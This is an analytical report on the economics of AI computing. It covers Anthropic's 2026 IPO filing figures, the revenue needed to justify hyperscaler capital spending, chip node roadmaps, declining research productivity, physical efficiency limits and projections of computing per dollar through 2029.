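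Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public gives the most detailed view of an AI developer's finances. The amended version of November 2, 2026 added the third quarter. The table draws on *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The computing costs are calculated from ratios published by Sacra, a research firm.

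| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | about $5.6 billion | about $9.9 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin excludes stock-based pay and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Between the two quarters, revenue grew by $5.4 billion and computing costs grew by $4.3 billion, or about 80 cents for each extra dollar of revenue.

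Rising rents for computing explain much of the squeeze on profit. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing on short-term commitments, about half its total, and told investors that it cost significantly more than similar capacity on multi-year contracts. If long contracts had halved that cost, a hypothetical figure, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.9 billion. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million.

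The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion. Sacra attributes $21.9 billion of it to non-cash changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing, so the operating result is a better guide to the business. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, instead blamed the net loss mainly on computing.

Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* puts Anthropic's gross margin at about 40 percent in 2025, up from minus 94 percent in 2024. The financial data company PitchBook (2026) estimated 44 percent for the second quarter of 2026, before Anthropic published that quarter's accounts. That estimate now looks low, because all of Anthropic's computing, including research, came to 48 percent of the quarter's revenue. The gross margin was therefore above 52 percent, unless serving customers involved large costs other than computing.

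Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it earns today. Its purchase commitments and leases total about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It must pay $70 billion of that within twelve months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. It has $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

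Anthropic must pay about $448 billion for computing before the end of 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year. To keep that cost at 58 cents per dollar of revenue, as in the third quarter, it would need about $180 billion of revenue a year, 2.7 times its current rate. Investors already expect more. PitchBook calculated that an earlier valuation of $965 billion implied revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, and by October the company was worth around $2 trillion. But most customers pay by use and many have no long-term contract, so Anthropic's revenue could fall much faster than its bills.

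OpenAI publishes much less. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts its revenue at an annual rate of over $40 billion in August 2026, triple the rate a year earlier. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Even a full year of revenue at August's rate would fall about $10 billion short of that, before salaries. Axios reported early in the year that OpenAI would burn $14 billion in 2026, but that projection may now be out of date. Investors cover the gap, and Microsoft reportedly helps by renting computing to OpenAI at below-market rates.

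### What revenue the spending needs

A simple calculation shows how much the owners must earn from one year's building. It takes the midpoint of the four companies' plans for 2026, $730 billion, and splits it as Alphabet does, with 65 percent for servers and networking and 35 percent for data centers. Servers last six years, as Alphabet assumes, and buildings fifteen. The owners want a return of 10 percent a year. The equal yearly payment that repays an asset is

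yearly payment = cost × return ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + return)^years)

Running costs come from Epoch AI's estimate of $0.9 billion a year for a data center that costs $38 billion to build.

| | Cost | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $474 billion | $109 billion |
| Data centers | $256 billion | $34 billion |
| Running costs | | $17 billion |
| Total | $730 billion | $160 billion |

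The owners therefore need about $160 billion of extra revenue a year, or 22 cents for each dollar they spent. This estimate excludes the cost of research and most staff. It also assumes that the whole $730 billion is AI spending, although some of it pays for ordinary cloud services, satellites and robots. Critics of the companies' accounts think it is more realistic to assume that servers last only three years, which would raise the revenue needed to about $240 billion a year.

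The annual requirement also grows as spending continues, and would reach about $960 billion by the end of six years at the 2026 rate. Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend around $1 trillion in 2027 alone.

Amazon's sales growth has so far exceeded what its spending requires. At 22 cents per dollar, its $128 billion of capital expenditure in 2025 must bring in $28 billion a year. Sales at its cloud unit, AWS, rose 39 percent to $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which adds about $52 billion a year. Some of that growth came from chips installed in 2026, and AWS has other costs, so the comparison somewhat overstates Amazon's lead. Its 2026 spending must bring in about $48 billion a year. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS to grow by 40 percent in 2027, which would add $74 billion.

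Meta has a harder time showing that its spending earns a return because it has no comparable cloud business. It told investors that Muse, its AI agent, takes a lot of computing to run, and that it expects to make Muse over ten times more cost-efficient within a year. Until then, advertising has to cover most of the cost.

People who use AI must pay more than $160 billion, because AI developers have to cover staff and other costs as well as rent. Anthropic came close to breaking even in the third quarter, when its revenue was 1.72 times its computing costs. If developers rented all the new capacity and needed the same ratio of revenue to computing costs, their customers would have to spend an extra $275 billion a year. If developers rented half, customers would have to spend about an extra $140 billion a year.

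The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August 2026, which is growth of about $110 billion a year. An estimate cited by You and Bye puts the whole generative AI market at nearly $200 billion, so other companies earn almost as much and could supply the rest of the growth. On these numbers, I think the 2026 spending will probably pay for itself, but with little to spare. If revenue growth fell to half its 2026 pace while construction continued, the newest data centers would not earn a 10 percent return.

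### Do new chip nodes now depend on AI?

AI buyers can justify nodes that phone and PC makers would struggle to justify on their own. Transistors cost more on N2 than they did on N5, so a designer needs a reason other than transistor cost to move. One node's drop in power use can save the owner of a large AI chip roughly $2,000 on electricity and buildings. A phone buyer gets longer battery life, which is worth far less.

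Nvidia reportedly wants to keep shipping about 15 million AI chips. If each chip has two dies the size of Rubin's, and each wafer yields 39 working dies, those chips would take about 770,000 wafers, or 64,000 a month over one year. By Bajarin's estimates, N2 or A16 production lines of that size would cost $36 billion to $38 billion, more than half of TSMC's 2026 budget.

In 2025 the main AI chip designers used only about 12 percent of advanced logic wafers, so AI was not yet the main source of funding for new nodes. Phone chip makers were among the first to book N2 capacity, so phones still help pay for the newest node. AI's share is rising quickly with Rubin, and chips for networking and ordinary servers in AI data centers add to it.

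That growing share leaves chipmakers exposed to decisions by a handful of customers. About a third of hyperscalers' spending on AI infrastructure goes to buildings and power, so Advisor Perspectives (2026) exaggerates in saying that every dollar of it is revenue for chipmakers. Still, a cut in capital expenditure would reduce revenue at Nvidia and then TSMC within a few quarters. TSMC can't respond as fast, because it has to commit to a node years in advance, and half-empty lines would cut deeply into its margin.

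The shortage gives TSMC some protection against a fall in demand. A Deutsche Bank analyst suggested in July that demand for its newest chips is 30 to 50 percent above what it can supply. If so, demand could fall by 23 to 33 percent before any production lines for those chips stood idle. The real margin is probably smaller, because customers who fear a shortage order more than they need, and they would cancel the excess first.

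## How long can the gains continue?

Physical limits will probably not stop chips from improving before the 2030s, but each new node already adds little. At the end of 2029, a dollar will probably buy three to five times as much AI computing as it did at the end of 2025. The gain could be smaller if memory stays expensive or chip designers run out of ways to get more from the same silicon. How much computing the world builds will depend more on how fast spending grows than on how much each dollar buys.

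### The nodes already announced

TSMC plans trial production of A14 in 2027 and volume production in 2028. It has scheduled two extensions for 2029: A13, which is slightly smaller, and A12, which delivers power through the back of the wafer, as A16 does. Samsung has moved its 1.4-nanometer node, SF1.4, from 2027 to 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Foundry updates process roadmap to move 1.4nm node to 2029*. The company wants to improve the yield of its 2-nanometer node first, partly to satisfy Tesla, which has a supply contract until 2033.

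| Year | TSMC | Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | A14 | Improved 2-nanometer versions |
| 2029 | A13 and A12 | SF1.4 |
| About 2030 | First use of High-NA lithography | First 1-nanometer-class node, also with High-NA |

Intel is several years ahead of TSMC in adopting High-NA lithography, according to *Intel опередила TSMC на несколько лет* (MPAK, 2026). That lead will matter to buyers only if Intel can also win customers and fill its factories.

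The 2028 date looks fairly safe. In November 2026 TSMC released version 0.9 of A14's design kit, a sign that the process is nearly ready for chip designers (Shilov, 2026, *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*). Wei told analysts in October that more customers were working on A14 than had been working on N2 at the same stage (张). Most chip designers will skip A16 and go straight from N2 to A14, according to Design & Reuse's *TSMC's roadmap shows most chipmakers moving from 2nm straight to A14*.

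New nodes now arrive more slowly and bring smaller gains. N3 entered volume production in late 2022 and N2 in late 2025, and A14 will probably follow nearly three years later, in 2028. A typical chip on A14 would be about 1.8 times as dense as one on N5 in 2020, a gain of 7 to 8 percent a year. Doubling every two years would have made it 16 times as dense.

High-NA machines will make little difference at first. They can print 8-nanometer features in one exposure, compared with 13 nanometers for current machines. But chipmakers already get below 13 nanometers by exposing a layer more than once, so the new machines mostly save steps. TSMC will begin using them in 2030 with standard-size masks, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030*. It plans a pilot line for masks twice as long in 2031 and wants them in advanced production by 2033. Until then, a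 High-NA machine can print the largest AI dies only in halves.

### Why each doubling takes more research

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They defined research productivity as

research productivity = yearly growth in chip density ÷ effective number of researchers

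"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" assumes that the number of transistors on a chip grows at a constant 35 percent a year, compounded continuously, which means it doubles about every two years. To estimate the number of researchers, the paper adds up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment, then divides the total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. This converts dollars into people and adjusts for talent, since companies pay less able researchers less, so those researchers add less to the total.

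Research effort measured this way rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while density kept growing at the same rate, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. That is a decline of 6.8 percent a year, or a halving about every ten years. In their working paper, Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation with different rules about whose research to count.

| Research counted | Fall in productivity, 1971–2014 |
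|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18 times |
| Each firm's research, scaled by the share of its patents that are in semiconductors | 8 times |
| All research at chip firms, with less weight on conglomerates and memory makers | 26 times |
| Intel only, scaled by its patents | 347 times |

The Intel figure is weak evidence about the industry, because Intel was tiny in 1971 and did only 0.4 percent of the research. The other three rows give a more believable range. But the main number is sensitive to the method, since it was more than 75 in a January 2017 draft.

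Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that Bloom and colleagues' result follows from how they define an idea. The economists assume that one idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, researchers would have become about 64,000 times more productive between 1971 and 2014, because chips were gaining transistors over a million times faster by the end of that period. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes a similar point. Chips went through about 25 doublings after the early 1970s, making them some 32 million times denser, so it's hardly surprising that the next doubling takes more people than the first.

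Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit, and that they were asking whether exponential growth is getting harder to sustain. That is the right question for forecasting computing, because forecasts assume steady percentage gains. If the number of transistors grew by a fixed amount each year, the percentage gains would keep shrinking.

Guzey and colleagues also question the head count. They assume that fewer of the patents are relevant, that talented people have moved into software and that chip companies have become old and slow. With four such adjustments, research productivity doubles instead of falling. But each adjustment is a guess, and even Guzey and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that the research needed to double chip density stayed constant. Adjusting research spending by consumer prices instead of wages matters less. The blog Nintil did this and still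 found that research productivity fell.

Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again* attributes much of the slowdown in the growth of computing power to falling research productivity. The density figures since 2020 fit that view. If density now grows at about a fifth of its old rate and chipmakers spend at least as much on research as they did in 2014, research productivity has fallen at least another fivefold since then.

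### Could AI do the research?

In this framework, AI would help by adding to the effective number of researchers. If research productivity keeps halving every ten years, AI tools that doubled every chip researcher's output once would offset about a decade of decline. For density to double every two years again, research effort would have to increase roughly fivefold and then keep growing.

Much of the work is physical, however. Engineers have to build machines, process test wafers through hundreds of steps, measure them and try again. If, hypothetically, such work took half of a project's time and AI made the other half instantaneous, the project would still take half as long as before. If a node takes five to seven years to develop, as TSMC estimates, engineers are already working on the ones due by about 2031.

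AI-assisted research could therefore speed up chip design and software well before it speeds up the development of new nodes. It probably can't yet replace the researchers in either field. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its work, and none met its standard for employees. The tasks didn't involve chip manufacturing, and models are improving quickly, so the test is weak evidence about the 2030s.

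### How close are the physical limits?

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, from 2022, forecast that conventional graphics processors would stop getting faster sometime between 2027 and 2035. The researchers fitted a model to 1,948 processors released from 2006 to 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of processor cores explained nearly all the progress. They extended both trends until each hit a limit, since transistors stop shrinking somewhere between 0.7 and 3 nanometers and a core needs some minimum number of transistors. The median dates for the two limits were 2030 and 2033. After that, forecast performance stays flat at between 100 trillion and a quadrillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers.

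Only part of that forecast has held up. It measured transistor size by the name of the node, and the names are more or less on schedule, with 1.4 nanometers in 2028 and a 1-nanometer class around 2030. But transistor density is far behind the old trend, so chips are approaching the limit more slowly than the model assumed. The model also left out stacked chips and the tensor cores that do most of an AI chip's arithmetic. The researchers had wanted to forecast performance per dollar but left out price because they found it too hard to estimate, as they explained in an online discussion of the work.

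Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, asked a different question: how little energy could one operation use? CMOS is the standard way of building circuits from transistors. They added up two costs:

energy per operation = (switches × energy per switch) + (wires × wire length × capacitance per length × voltage²)

One study estimated the maximum energy efficiency of chips from the number of transistor switches an operation needs and the energy each switch uses. A 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, and perhaps a tenth of them switch at any moment, so the lowest plausible number of switches is 30. Erasing a bit of information always releases some heat (Landauer's principle), which sets a minimum energy per switch, and a reliable switch needs at least ten times that minimum. The study gave each quantity a range and drew random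 values from the ranges. The middle estimate was about 290 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times what an H100 achieves, with a plausible range of 50 to 1,000 times.

Much of that room depends on lowering the voltage. The researchers allowed for voltages between 0.1 and 0.6, while chips now run at roughly 0.65 volts. Going from 0.65 volts to 0.1 would cut the energy used by the wires about 42-fold, but for twenty years leakage has kept designers from making large voltage cuts. A factor of 200 is therefore better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

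Ho and colleagues cite a past rate at which the energy efficiency of graphics processors doubled every 2.7 years. At that rate, chips would use up the factor of 200 in about 21 years, or around 2043 counting from the H100. Progress since the H100 has been much slower at 16 bits. A Rubin chip does about four times as many 16-bit operations a second as an H100 but draws 2.6 to 3.3 times as much power, so it does only 20 to 55 percent more work per joule after four years. At 55 percent every four years, using up the factor of 200 would take almost half a century. Nvidia has concentrated on shorter number formats, where the gains were larger.

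The energy needed to move data may matter sooner than the limit on arithmetic efficiency. In the figures that Ho and colleagues collected, reading one bit from external memory takes about 5 picojoules, as much as 33 multiplications of 16-bit numbers. Even a perfect logic die would not reduce the energy used to read that memory.

Other technologies could go further. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that efficiency could improve about a millionfold if chips came close to Landauer's minimum. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle use even less energy. Neither is on any foundry's roadmap, and Ho and colleagues excluded reversible designs because these would require substantially redesigning today's hardware.

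### Larger packages and stacked dies

Chipmakers can keep adding transistors to a product without shrinking them. The H100 of 2022 has 80 billion transistors and Rubin has 336 billion, so the count has doubled about every two years. Moore's law is still on schedule by that measure, but most of the increase comes from using more silicon.

TSMC can probably keep making larger packages for several years. Its largest packages now have five times the area that one lithography exposure can print, and it is developing versions with nine and fourteen times that area, according to 张. The largest of these would have room for nearly three times as many dies and memory stacks as today's largest, but it would also need nearly three times as much of everything inside it, so a bigger package doesn't by itself make computing cheaper.

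Stacking logic dies has a similar limit. Each layer comes from its own wafer, so stacking doesn't make a transistor cheaper, and the bonding adds cost and can ruin good dies. Stacking mainly helps by shortening wires, which saves energy because moving data uses so much of it. But the layers also trap each other's heat, which is a serious problem for a chip that already draws 2,000 watts.

### What a dollar may buy in four years

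Computing per dollar grew about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a range of 36 to 66 percent. The table projects that range four years ahead, along with two slower rates.

| Basis | Growth per year | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| Top of Epoch AI's range | 66% | 7.6 times |
| Middle | 49% | 4.9 times |
| Bottom | 36% | 3.4 times |
| Graphics processors, 2006–2021 | 33% | 3.1 times |
| From GB300 to Rubin, at rack prices | about 14% | 1.7 times |

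In 2022, Epoch AI considered the 2006–2021 rate its most reliable estimate of how fast the hardware itself improves. In the last row, which uses 4-bit arithmetic, Rubin does about 1.2 times as much computation per dollar spent on racks as the GB300, which arrived about 1.4 years earlier. One generation, bought when memory prices were extreme, doesn't establish a trend, but it shows how far below 49 percent the gains can fall.

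The A14 node won't close that gap, because by itself it would make each computation only about 3 to 8 percent cheaper, after a wait of nearly three years. The larger gains of 2023 to 2025 came mostly from changes in Blackwell's design and pricing that Nvidia would find hard to repeat.

Two other changes could raise average performance per dollar without any new technology, though each could happen only once. Nvidia could charge less. If its gross margin fell from 75 to 60 percent with costs unchanged, a dollar would buy 1.6 times as much, more than a year's growth at 49 percent. Spending could also move to chips that companies design for themselves. In Epoch AI's data for the last quarter of 2025, moving a tenth of all spending from GB300s to Google's TPU v6e would have raised the average by about 15 percent, though part of that gain comes only from how Epoch AI prices Google's chips.

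The prices expected for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2027 would add about 21 percent to the hourly cost of a Blackwell chip, cancelling roughly six months of growth at the trend rate. If memory makers add enough capacity to bring prices down after 2027, buyers would regain that growth.

Rental prices have swung much more than purchase prices. Blackwell rents rose about 3.3 times between February and November 2026, which wiped out three years of growth at 49 percent a year for anyone renting at the new price. If rents fall back toward what the chips cost their owners, computing will get cheaper for renters faster than any chip roadmap implies.

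The 49 percent figure also counts only peak arithmetic, and memory bandwidth per dollar has grown more slowly. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which should better reflect the cost of running models.

### Why spending matters more than the node

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* forecasts when AI might reach human-level performance. It multiplies investment by hardware performance per dollar to get the number of operations a developer can afford, adjusts for better algorithms, and compares the result with an estimate of how much computing human-level performance requires. A new node affects the forecast only through performance per dollar, and it is one of several contributors to that figure.

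In recent years, the growth in AI computing has come mostly from higher spending. Epoch AI's figures show quarterly spending on AI chips rising from about $3.8 billion in early 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, in constant dollars. Spending rose 16-fold and the computing bought per dollar rose 2.5-fold, so the computing sold per quarter rose about 40-fold, or 5.3 doublings. Higher spending accounts for four of those doublings. Almost none of the rest came from a newer node, since most of the money went to chips from TSMC's 5-nanometer family throughout.

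The same arithmetic applies to the next four years. The 37 percent in the table is the growth in capital expenditure if the four biggest cloud companies go from about $730 billion in 2026 to the $1 trillion that Fitzgerald expects for 2027. Their spending had recently been growing by about 70 percent a year.

| Growth in spending per year | Performance per dollar grows 36% | 49% | 66% |
|---|---|---|---|
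| None | 3.4 times | 4.9 times | 7.6 times |
| 37% | 12 times | 17 times | 27 times |
| 70% | 29 times | 41 times | 63 times |

The answer differs by a factor of 2.2 between the lowest and highest hardware estimates, and by a factor of more than eight between the top and bottom rows. The bottom row would require the four companies to spend about $6 trillion a year by 2030, so it is closer to an upper bound than a forecast.

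Performance per dollar matters more to the cost of a single training run. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* judged that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be technically possible by 2030. Such a run would cost about $420 billion on H100s at $3 an hour, running at 40 percent of their peak speed. On the average chip of late 2029, it would cost about $37 billion if performance per dollar grows 49 percent a year and hourly costs follow, or $24 billion to $53 billion over the whole range of growth rates. Anthropic would pay roughly $37 billion for a year of computing at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Developers may not need runs that large, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than a thousandth as much computing to train.
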